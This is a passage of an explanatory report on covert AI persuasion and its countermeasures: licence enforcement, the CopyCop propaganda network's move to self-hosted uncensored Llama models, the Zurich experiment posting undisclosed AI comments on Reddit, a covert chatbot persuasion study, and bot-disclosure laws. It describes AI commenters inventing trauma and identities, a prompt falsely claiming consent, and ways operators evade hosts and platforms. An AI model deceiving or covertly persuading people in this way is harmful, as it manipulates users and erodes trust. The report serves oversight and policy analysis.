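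Meta cannot enforce its licence until it finds out that something is wrong. It says in its FAQ that once someone has downloaded Llama, it cannot see what goes into the model or what comes out unless the person publishes it or sends it to Meta. Public chatbots should be identifiable, because Meta requires products that run on Llama to display the words "Built with Llama". If the tutor's operators left the notice out, that violation would be much easier to judge than deception. But someone would need to know that the tutor ran on Llama, and services sometimes rename the open models they use.

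Meta also has nobody to sue if an operator is anonymous, and a foreign operator can usually ignore a Californian court. Ofcom has had trouble collecting fines from American websites even under an Act of Parliament, and Meta would have only a contract. A licence can do little to deter CopyCop, the Russian propaganda network that runs altered Llama models on its own machines.

### Removing the singing Xi Jinping

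The clearest removal to cite licence terms was Hugging Face's removal of models of Xi Jinping singing, which did not involve Meta. By November 2023 Hugging Face had disabled two of them, one bearing his name and the other referring to Winnie-the-Pooh, the cartoon bear his critics compare him to. Their makers had used so-vits-svc, free software that converts one singing voice into another. Its developers forbade all "religious and political activities".

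A co-founder of Hugging Face quoted this rule in *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the page of one of the models. The co-founder added that impersonating someone without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules, and invited anyone who disagreed with the decision to reply. Users objected that the Biden models were still up, and one linked to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

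The licence might explain the difference if the makers of the Biden models had used other software. The rule against impersonation can't explain it, since Biden presumably hadn't consented to the use of his voice either. Hugging Face may just have acted on the complaint it received. In *takedown-notices*, Hugging Face's public archive of removal requests, one notice about a Xi voice model is labelled as coming from the author of so-vits-svc. The notice is 83 bytes long, about one short sentence. If the label is right, the software's author got a satirical model taken down with that notice, without a lawyer or a court. Hugging Face published no request for the Winnie-the-Pooh model.

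GitHub responded differently to a similar demand in 2021, when a Beijing industry association asked it to remove programs that imitated Xi's speech, saying they broke Chinese law. Gorwa and Veale found many of the projects still available to visitors with European addresses. Hugging Face could have made the same choice, but it could cite a breach of the licence, which sounded like a technical reason, so it did not have to say whether it thought mocking Xi was acceptable.

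### Firms with something to lose

The best argument for model licences is that most of the companies between a model and its audience are not anonymous, foreign or indifferent to lawsuits. Meta's policy forbids people to use Llama for the purposes it lists or to "allow others" to do so. An inference provider that knew a customer was running a recruiter's chatbot on Llama, and kept serving him, would also be in breach. Meta's FAQ names Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Groq and Cerebras among the companies that host or distribute Llama, and all of them would probably rather lose one customer than quarrel with Meta. Some may be able to check what a customer's chatbot is writing, which Meta cannot do. The customer could switch to a model under Apache 2.0, but by then the provider would know what he was doing and could refuse him under its own rules.

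Meta could also enforce its licence terms against Gab, which offers Llama in its app. Offering Llama as an ordinary assistant does not break Meta's rules, but if Arya runs on Llama, its instructions about the Holocaust would give Meta solid grounds for ending Gab's licence. Gab would lose little, though, since it has other models to offer.

Licences could be more useful to model hubs. Hugging Face bans content that violates "an applicable License", so it could remove every uncensored Llama 4 without guessing how anyone intends to use it. Meta also requires the names of published altered versions to begin with "Llama", so the versions that comply are easy to find. Uploaders could drop the name, but people searching for "Llama" would then miss their models. This wouldn't work for gpt-oss or Muse Glimmer, because altering them doesn't break their licences.

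A hub that relied on licences would also enforce whatever terms developers wrote, and Hugging Face has no fixed list of licences that it recognises. The licence for Baichuan 2, a Chinese language model, forbids users to break the laws of the People's Republic of China. If Hugging Face applied that term as literally as it applied the one in so-vits-svc, it would have to remove a version of Baichuan 2 altered to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre freely.

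## CopyCop: a propaganda network that runs its own models

Meta can't use its licence to stop an operator in Moscow who keeps a copy of Llama on his own machine. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016, is very likely such an operator. Researchers believe he runs CopyCop, a network of fake news websites that publish pro-Russian articles in English, French, German and other languages. Recorded Future, a cyber threat research company, named the network. Others consider it part of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign of faked videos and invented scandals.

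CopyCop writes articles, and nobody has reported that it offers a chatbot to the public. But it is probably the best-documented case of a propagandist who replaced Western AI services with open-weight models, and a chatbot's operator would have to do the same if those services refused him.

### From ChatGPT to a server in an apartment

Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) described twelve linked websites with names such as the Boston Times and the Miami Chronicle. Excluding the oldest, the sites had published more than 19,000 articles by March 2024, and each seemed to post automatically once an hour. The operators took stories from outlets including Fox News, Al Jazeera and the French newspaper La Croix, and had a language model rewrite them with a political slant. More than 90 articles on one site still contained the instruction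 to the model to take a conservative line against President Macron's liberal policies. Other leftover text led Recorded Future to conclude that the models were very likely OpenAI's. A press report from May 2024, copied in the AI Incident Database, also names ChatGPT and describes Dougan working from an apartment crowded with servers.

On 31 December 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that works with Russian military intelligence (the GRU), and on its director, Valery Korovin. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the centre had built a server for its AI tools to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block the work. The GRU helped pay for the server, at least 100 websites, and the rent of the apartment where the server was kept.

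Refusals by Western companies probably contributed to the change. Belton (2024) reported in *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* that the GRU made some of its payments to Dougan after his sites began to have access problems. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained about bias, saying that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and that Russia needed to train AI from its own perspective.

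The network grew quickly after the move. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted more than 300 new sites between January and September 2025, 94 of them aimed at Germany's federal election. The rest included imitation local newspapers in the United States and France, a fake independence movement in Alberta, and a fake fact-checking service with pages in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Recorded Future thought the articles now probably came from two uncensored versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on servers the operators ran themselves.

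### How sure Recorded Future is

The company considers it almost certain that CopyCop still uses language models to rewrite articles, and very likely that CopyCop runs uncensored models itself, though it is less sure which models these are.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that CopyCop hosts its own models. An article of 19 February 2025 contained a stray message in which the model gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. In March, an address linked to Dougan showed the login page of Open WebUI, a free chat interface for self-hosted models. Dougan told French journalists in June that he did not rely on commercial services, and their film showed a script that restarted Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. He had also mentioned an "uncensored" Llama at the Moscow round table. He likes to boast, so his statements are weaker evidence, but the login page and the script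 don't depend on his word.

The evidence that CopyCop uses two particular model files is much weaker. Recorded Future looked for a Llama model with about the right knowledge cutoff, chose one with 8 billion parameters and a cutoff of March 2023, and named its two most popular uncensored versions on Hugging Face and in Ollama's library. Models often misstate their own cutoff, as the company acknowledges, and choosing by popularity is only a reasonable guess. The company also calls the original model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others. It writes in its key findings that CopyCop is "likely" using both versions, but later writes that CopyCop is "potentially" using one of them. One of the two belongs to the Dolphin family, which the network of fake conservatives on X had adopted in 2024.

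In November 2026 hackers published files from Dougan's computers. The German newsroom CORRECTIV checked samples of the files against other data, and one person confirmed having sent an email found among them (Bernhard, 2026, *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront*). The files include a simulation of the program that Dougan wrote to mass-produce articles. According to *Dougan-Leak* (Wannenmacher, 2026), the program had filled more than 40 websites, and it instructed the AI to write from a pro-Russian perspective.

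Dougan had also been using Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, so he had not given up Western services altogether. It is also unclear whether he ever trained a model on Russian material. He admitted at the round table that he had asked the state news agency TASS for its articles, and the leak contains a draft request for Russian news archives, but CORRECTIV could not tell whether he had sent it. He may not have needed this material, because a plain instruction to take Russia's side seems to have been enough for CopyCop's articles, just as a list of opinions was enough for Gab's Arya.

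Recorded Future believes that uncensored models hold the network back, because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following other instructions. Some articles contained failed attempts at the output format the program expected. But the sites had also published leftover text when they used OpenAI's models, so the operators' haste may explain the mistakes as much as the models do. Researchers could collect these mistakes because CopyCop published them on public web pages. A chatbot would make the same mistakes in private conversations that only its users would see.

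### How large a model needs a data centre

A Llama the size of CopyCop's takes up 4 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, so it fits on a laptop. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.4 terabytes at the same compression, 350 times as much. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an operator would need at least 18 of them just to load Kimi K3.

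| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits | What can hold it | Effect on opinion, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (small) | 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop | 5.9 |
| Qwen1.5 | 72 billion | 36 GB | A desktop with two large graphics cards | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (large) | 405 billion | 203 GB | A server with at least three H100s | 8.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | A data centre | Not tested |

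*Sizes count the weights alone. The effects are those Hackenburg's team measured without persuasion tuning; the small Llama's comes from a different experiment from the other two.*

Hosting is therefore a chokepoint for the largest open models, because few operators can buy the equipment these models need and only a limited number of companies rent it out. Smaller models can also be persuasive, and hosting is not a chokepoint for them. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen was as persuasive as the 2024 GPT-4o in Hackenburg's study, and a determined person could run it at home. Compressing the model might make it slightly less persuasive, but the study did not test this.

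A home computer could also handle more conversations than one might expect. In a request to Claude, Dougan mentioned producing 43,000 articles a month, or about one a minute. At 600 words each, that is nearly 26 million words. A seven-turn conversation with 200-word replies takes 1,400 words, so the same output would cover about 18,000 conversations a month, or 600 a day. The 43,000 is his own unverified figure, and he may not have produced all the articles on his own server. A chatbot would also need spare capacity for busy hours, because people expect replies within seconds, while articles can wait. Still, 600 conversations a day would be plenty for a recruiter and quite a lot for the history tutor.

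CopyCop keeps its model separate from its websites, and a chatbot's operator could do the same. Visitors would open a page on a rented server, which would pass each question to a machine in the operator's apartment and send back the reply. A hosting company could close the page, as many did to Kiwi Farms, but the operator would still have the model and every conversation and would only need to put up another page.

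### Checking the customers who rent

Operators who want a bigger model or a bigger audience have to rent computing power. Adam Hadley, the head of Tech Against Terrorism, who had warned about Gab's chatbots, argued in July 2026 that the duty to prevent misuse should extend along a model's supply chain. He thought inference providers in particular were well placed to make proportionate checks on customers running uncensored models at scale.

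How well this works would depend on what the provider sells. A company that offers a list of models knows which ones are uncensored and can ask heavy users why they want one. A cloud company that rents out bare machines doesn't normally know what its customers run on them, and most customers would object if it looked. A check triggered by an uncensored model would also miss the tutor, because an ordinary model will argue politely for a cause. It would be more useful against a fraudster who wants a large model to lie fluently to thousands of people at once. CopyCop would escape the check because it runs a 4-gigabyte model on its own server.

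The law requires less of these companies than Hadley asks of them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but a year later it had not put the rule into force. Even under that rule, a company would have learned more about who its customer was than about what the customer's chatbot was saying.

Sanctions already create a firmer duty, because the Treasury's order generally forbids Americans to provide money, goods or services to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. But on 29 January 2025, four weeks after the sanctions were announced, CopyCop's operators registered 35 new domain names for websites aimed at Americans. Recorded Future traced the sites to a server address belonging to Akamai, an American cloud company, and found that Cloudflare shielded most of them. The two companies may not have known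 who was behind the sites. The operators sign up with throwaway email addresses, and Recorded Future listed at least 43 for the French sites alone. An identity check might have made this harder, although the Treasury also describes facilitators inside the United States, who could presumably have signed up in their own names.

### The accounts that OpenAI can close

A company that runs a closed model can ban a propagandist as soon as it notices him. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, announced that the company had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts from Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel.

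OpenAI could do this because the operators' requests passed through its computers. Those requests can reveal what an operator is planning as well as what he publishes, so each ban also gives investigators evidence. In the leaked chats, for example, Dougan told Claude how many articles he was producing. Other requests would have revealed little. Claude suggested wording that would sound natural to French speakers for a planned European website about freedom of expression, which any translator might ask for.

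Meta cannot see what Dougan's copy of Llama produces and has no account to close. The threat of a ban may even encourage operators to move to open models, where they are harder to watch. But operators lose something by moving, or Dougan would not have gone back to Claude for his French text. A company that closes such accounts quickly leaves the operator with the weaker model on his own server.

### What still reaches the network

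CopyCop quickly replaced the websites it lost after being exposed. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that CopyCop's French site and several British ones had gone offline after the first report appeared on 9 May, but that the operators had registered nearly all of 120 new domain names between 10 and 12 May. They also moved most of the new sites from Russian servers to those of DigitalOcean, an American company, which probably made them look less Russian. In 2025 they began hosting copies of some French sites under the addresses of others, so that a copy would stay online if a registrar took back the original site's name.

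Researchers had linked CopyCop's original sites through the software that counted their visitors, and the operators left it off the new ones. They could no longer measure their traffic in detail, which made it harder to show results to a sponsor. A chatbot's operator would not have this problem, because he could see from the conversations who was using it.

Sanctions have made it riskier to knowingly help CopyCop, but they haven't stopped the network. In December 2025, the Council of the EU added Dougan to its sanctions list for operating it. A listing freezes a person's assets and bars EU citizens and companies from giving him money or other economic resources, as Politis' *EU Imposes New Sanctions Over Russian Hybrid Threats and Disinformation* explains. That month the German government summoned the Russian ambassador over interference in Germany's federal election. Hock's *Hack Exposes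 Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (2026) reports that Storm-1516 nevertheless tried to stir up voters before two German state elections in 2026. In September, DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) reported on another set of targets.

Publicity did not embarrass Dougan, who sent the Washington Post's article about his work with the GRU to all his friends and to people he barely knew (Lyndell, 2026, *Johnny on the spot*). His troubles in 2026 came mostly from Russia. He was short of money, at odds with the people he worked for and threatening to leave for Belarus. In March, after the Russian internet regulator started blocking Telegram and tightened its limits on VPNs, he complained to friends that the restrictions would "shut us off completely". Keeping a server in his own apartment protected him from foreign hosts, but it still needed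 a connection to the outside world, which the Russian state controlled.

Card companies have no leverage over an operator funded by an intelligence service, but the service might stop paying him if his work produced nothing.

### Who read the articles

The AI-written articles had hardly any audience in 2024. Recorded Future found in early June that, apart from one new French site, the network's AI content had seen "little to no amplification" on social media. The stories that spread were made by people. On 1 April a CopyCop site claimed that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought Highgrove House, King Charles's former home, for £20 million, and one post about it got more than 250,000 views in a day. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, put the total views of Dougan's fabrications in 2024 at 67 million and noted that some had come up in congressional debates.

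These figures are compatible because they count different things. NewsGuard's total covers fake news reports and videos of invented whistleblowers, which human operators planned and pro-Russian influencers passed on. The rewritten articles mainly made the websites look like real newspapers, so a visitor who followed a link to the Highgrove story would find local news and sport around it. Of the 35 American sites registered in January 2025, only six had carried an original CopyCop story or appeared on social media by September. The other 29 were apparently in reserve.

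Researchers also disagree about how much the views mattered. Recorded Future (2024) judged in August 2024 that Russia was highly active in trying to influence the American election but had negligible impact. A year later it called CopyCop's impact significant because the network's stories regularly spread across several social platforms. Neither judgement was based on measuring anyone's beliefs. A view may last only a second, and many of the people who shared the Highgrove story presumably disliked Zelensky already.

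CopyCop suggests that a chatbot operator who controls the model could still struggle to reach an audience. Dougan had a model that nobody could take away, state funding and hundreds of websites, but he still needed influencers on other companies' platforms to get a story read. X or YouTube could reduce his audience more by acting against those accounts than any web host could by closing his sites.

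Dougan may have found a way to reach chatbot users without running a chatbot of his own. According to Wannenmacher, he wanted other companies' AI systems to find his articles when they search the web. Someone who asked an ordinary chatbot about Ukraine might then get a claim from CopyCop, with a source that looked like an American newspaper. The leak doesn't show that this worked. If it did, the companies that run the chatbots and search engines could exclude the network's known web addresses, hundreds of which Recorded Future has published.

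## Reddit, 2024 to 2025: undisclosed AI commenters on a discussion forum

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on Reddit, a site of forums moderated by volunteers, without disclosing that they had used AI. Unlike Dougan, who had to find readers for his websites, they posted where people were already reading. They needed accounts, but no app store, payment processor or web host.

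The Zurich team chose r/changemyview, a forum with nearly four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster awards its writer a "delta". The forum forbids undisclosed AI comments. The team wanted to know how persuasive AI is to people who, unlike paid survey participants, don't know they are in a study.

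### Sixteen drafts for every comment

The team described its method in an unsigned draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each post, AI models wrote 16 replies, another model chose one, and a researcher checked that reply for harmful content before it appeared.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For the first kind, the models received only the post. For the second, they also received another model's guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's last 100 posts and comments. Both kinds came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

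404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* revealed that the instructions for guessing users' characteristics included a false statement that the users had given informed consent. The request would have looked like an ordinary study to an employee of a closed-model company who came across it.

The AI commenters also made up personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to have been a victim of statutory rape at 15, one that wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Another posed as a trauma counsellor, as the recruiter in our example would.

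### How persuasive the comments were

| Who wrote the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% |
| GPT-4o tuned on winning comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Models that saw only the post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Models that also had a guessed profile | 18.0% | 13–25% |

*Results in the Zurich team's draft.*

The profiles made no clear difference, since the last two intervals overlap almost entirely. The tuned model did worse than the untuned mixture, but its group was also the only one without Claude and Llama, so tuning may not be the reason. The draft pools the results of the three models, so Llama's share of the success is unknown.

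The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because users had deleted the rest. If people who deleted their posts were less likely to have changed their minds, the rates are too high. If none of them had changed their minds and the deletions fell evenly across the groups, the 16.8 per cent rate would drop to about 7.6 per cent, still nearly three times the human rate.

The human figure includes comments that people wrote in a minute, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The team partly addressed this by comparing its results with those of individual users who had written at least 30 comments in a year, and the replies that used profiles did better than 99 per cent of them. But the AI could invent a trauma to suit the argument, which an honest commenter can't do, and the draft doesn't separate the effect of the invented life stories from that of the reasoning. A delta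 is also an easy public gesture, and nobody asked the posters a month later what they thought.

Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that many Reddit accounts may be automated, so the models could have been persuading other models. This seems a less serious problem for the comparison with human commenters, because they would have been arguing with the same accounts.

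### Thirty-four accounts

The researchers opened 34 accounts. Within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, so they could still read the forum but nobody else could see their posts. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the other 13 kept posting, with 10 to 15 comments a day in a forum that receives about 7,000. Over four months the accounts made 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas, according to a copy of 404 Media's report on the site Administrata.

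Outsiders can seldom tell what share of fake accounts a platform catches, because nobody knows how many there are. Here the researchers knew the total, and Reddit caught 21 of their accounts, or 62 per cent. That figure is not a reliable guide to other operators, because one team ran all the accounts and a single shared feature could have exposed several at once. Reddit has not explained how it identified the 21 or why it missed the rest. It apparently caught none after the first two weeks.

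Users also never raised a concern that AI had written the comments, according to the draft. The experiment came to light because the researchers wrote to the forum's moderators in March 2025, as their plan required. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and told members on 26 April in a notice that AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. They listed the 13 surviving accounts and left the comments up so that people could see what they had been replying to.

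All the listed accounts had been suspended by 28 April, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit told Research Live that it had found most of the accounts before the disclosure and had since improved its automated tools (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

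The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators found that the team had switched from the values-based arguments in its application to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The university first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal, but within days the researchers decided not to publish. They later apologised and stopped using the data.

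The researchers had argued that the question mattered enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that asking for consent would have spoiled the test. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University thought it had damaged the forum, because members now had reason to wonder whether they were arguing with people. A malicious operator would do the same damage and, unlike the researchers, would not tell the moderators afterwards.

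### Eight weeks of hints

The Zurich bots joined arguments that people had asked for. A chatbot that waits for visitors has to bring up its cause without being asked. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* is the best test so far of whether that works. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot service and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned the participants to three groups for another eight weeks.

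In the covert group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the same chatbot without that instruction. During the final survey, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

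The covert campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the open conversation. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was barely statistically significant, at 0.034 standard deviations compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

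Part of the explanation is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 per cent never saw any mention of basic income.

But the people it did reach hardly changed their views either. Their estimated shift was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, against 212 in the open chat. Timing also favored the open conversation, because the survey asked for people's opinions as soon as it ended. In a side experiment on social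 media, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations right after the conversations had shrunk to 0.101 three weeks later. Fading might explain some of the gap, but not a tenfold difference.

The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it. An operator who pushes harder for a bigger effect will probably lose more users.

The history tutor might do better than these results suggest, because people would come to it with questions about history, and the movement behind it has opinions on the subject. Its operators could also train the model to persuade, whereas Velez and his colleagues only instructed theirs to. On the other hand, the researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, while the tutor's visitors could leave after one.

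One of the two models behind the service, DeepSeek V3.2, is open-weight, and in a separate test a single open conversation with it moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations, so model quality was not the obstacle. This gives an operator a strong reason to go where people are already arguing. On r/changemyview, the Zurich team could argue as forcefully as it liked and had to hide only who was arguing, which required accounts that Reddit could close.

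### What a platform can see

A hosting company sees the traffic in and out of a rented machine, and an app store sees the app and its answers to whatever the reviewer asks. A social platform has a record of each account from the day it opens, including when and how often it posts, what it votes for, and whether it shares a connection or a pattern of behaviour with other accounts. These records may reveal a group of accounts that appeared together and behave alike, even though a single polite comment about teachers' pay would reveal nothing.

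A chatbot needs an account to post, whether it runs on GPT-4o, Llama or an obscure uncensored model, so a platform can act without knowing which model wrote the text. This makes account enforcement one of the few measures that work equally well against closed and open models. It also keeps working as the models' prose improves.

Reddit now checks accounts for signs of automation from the moment people create them and cancels about two million suspicious votes a day, according to 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026). It also stops about 25,000 posts and comments a day (Hutchinson, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, 2026) and removes about 100,000 accounts a day (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026). Most of what it removes is probably ordinary spam.

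A platform sees much less once a conversation moves elsewhere. If the tutor ran on its own website, Reddit could remove only the accounts that posted links to it. If the recruiter met a teenager on a Reddit forum and continued in a private app, Reddit would have only the first few messages. X had an easier job with Gab's Arya because it answered strangers under its own name.

### Accusing real people

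Any method that catches more bots will also flag more people. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which bots run 1,000, and its filter catches 62 per cent of the bots while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the people. It will flag 620 bots and 9,990 people, so about 94 per cent of its accusations will be false. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent it would still flag 999 people to find those 620 bots. (The error rates for people are invented for illustration.)

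Banning everyone the filter flags would therefore be unjust. Under rules that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced in March 2026, the site may instead require an account that looks automated to show that a person is using it, through a passkey or a face scan on the user's own device. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reported that accounts that fail may face restrictions, and that Reddit does not plan to ask for names. Legitimate bots carry an "App" label.

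Even this has a drawback on a site where people talk about things they would not discuss under their own names. A man who really was abused at 15 has more to fear from a request for a face scan than a spammer does. Huffman has also discussed stricter methods, according to Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026), and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian wrote that he did not know how to sell face-scanning to the site's users.

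The checks also establish only that a person is present. Reddit still allows people to post AI-written text, and Huffman expects that to become a normal way of communicating. The Zurich researchers maintained that they had not strictly broken the rule against bots because one of them reviewed and posted every comment. Since a person was behind each of the 13 accounts, Reddit would have had to identify them by their activity as a group.

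### Bots that must declare themselves

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required the provider of any system that talks directly with people to make sure they know it is an AI (Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Mondaq, 2026). The European Commission has written guidelines on the details, which apply only once they are formally adopted in all the EU's languages, but the duty applies regardless (European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

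An operator who builds a chatbot on a downloaded model and offers it to Europeans would probably count as its provider, so the tutor would have to disclose that it is a machine. It could do so and still hide the cause it promotes, which the rule does not require it to disclose. The recruiter posing as a human counsellor would break the law from the first message.

A separate duty covers AI-written text on matters of public interest. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* notes an exception for text under human review or editorial control. People had reviewed the Zurich comments, but the Act also expects someone to take editorial responsibility, which an anonymous account does not do.

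California's law is older and narrower. Since July 2019 it has forbidden anyone to use a bot that hides its artificial identity in order to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote (CalMatters, *AB 410*, 2025). According to *California Bot Disclosure Law (SB 1001)*, it applies only on platforms with at least 10 million monthly visitors in the United States. Operators who disclose the bot are not liable. The law would cover a seller of worthless investments, but not a recruiter who wants neither a sale nor a vote, and it probably wouldn't have covered the Zurich bots.

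California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) describes a bill that would have widened the law because generative AI had made such bots much more common. The bill has been stuck in committee since August 2025. The state amended its AI Transparency Act in September 2026, but the labels that the Act already makes AI companies offer are for images, video and audio (CalMatters, 2026), so they don't cover a chatbot's text replies.

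Both the EU and California put the duty to disclose on whoever supplies or runs the bot, so an authority has to identify that person before it can fine them. Fraudsters who are already breaking other laws will ignore the requirement, although honest companies will comply. A market regulator in Dublin can do little to an operator in Moscow. Reddit needed much less information to shadow-ban 21 accounts. It did not know that they belonged to a university, which still has not said who ran them.
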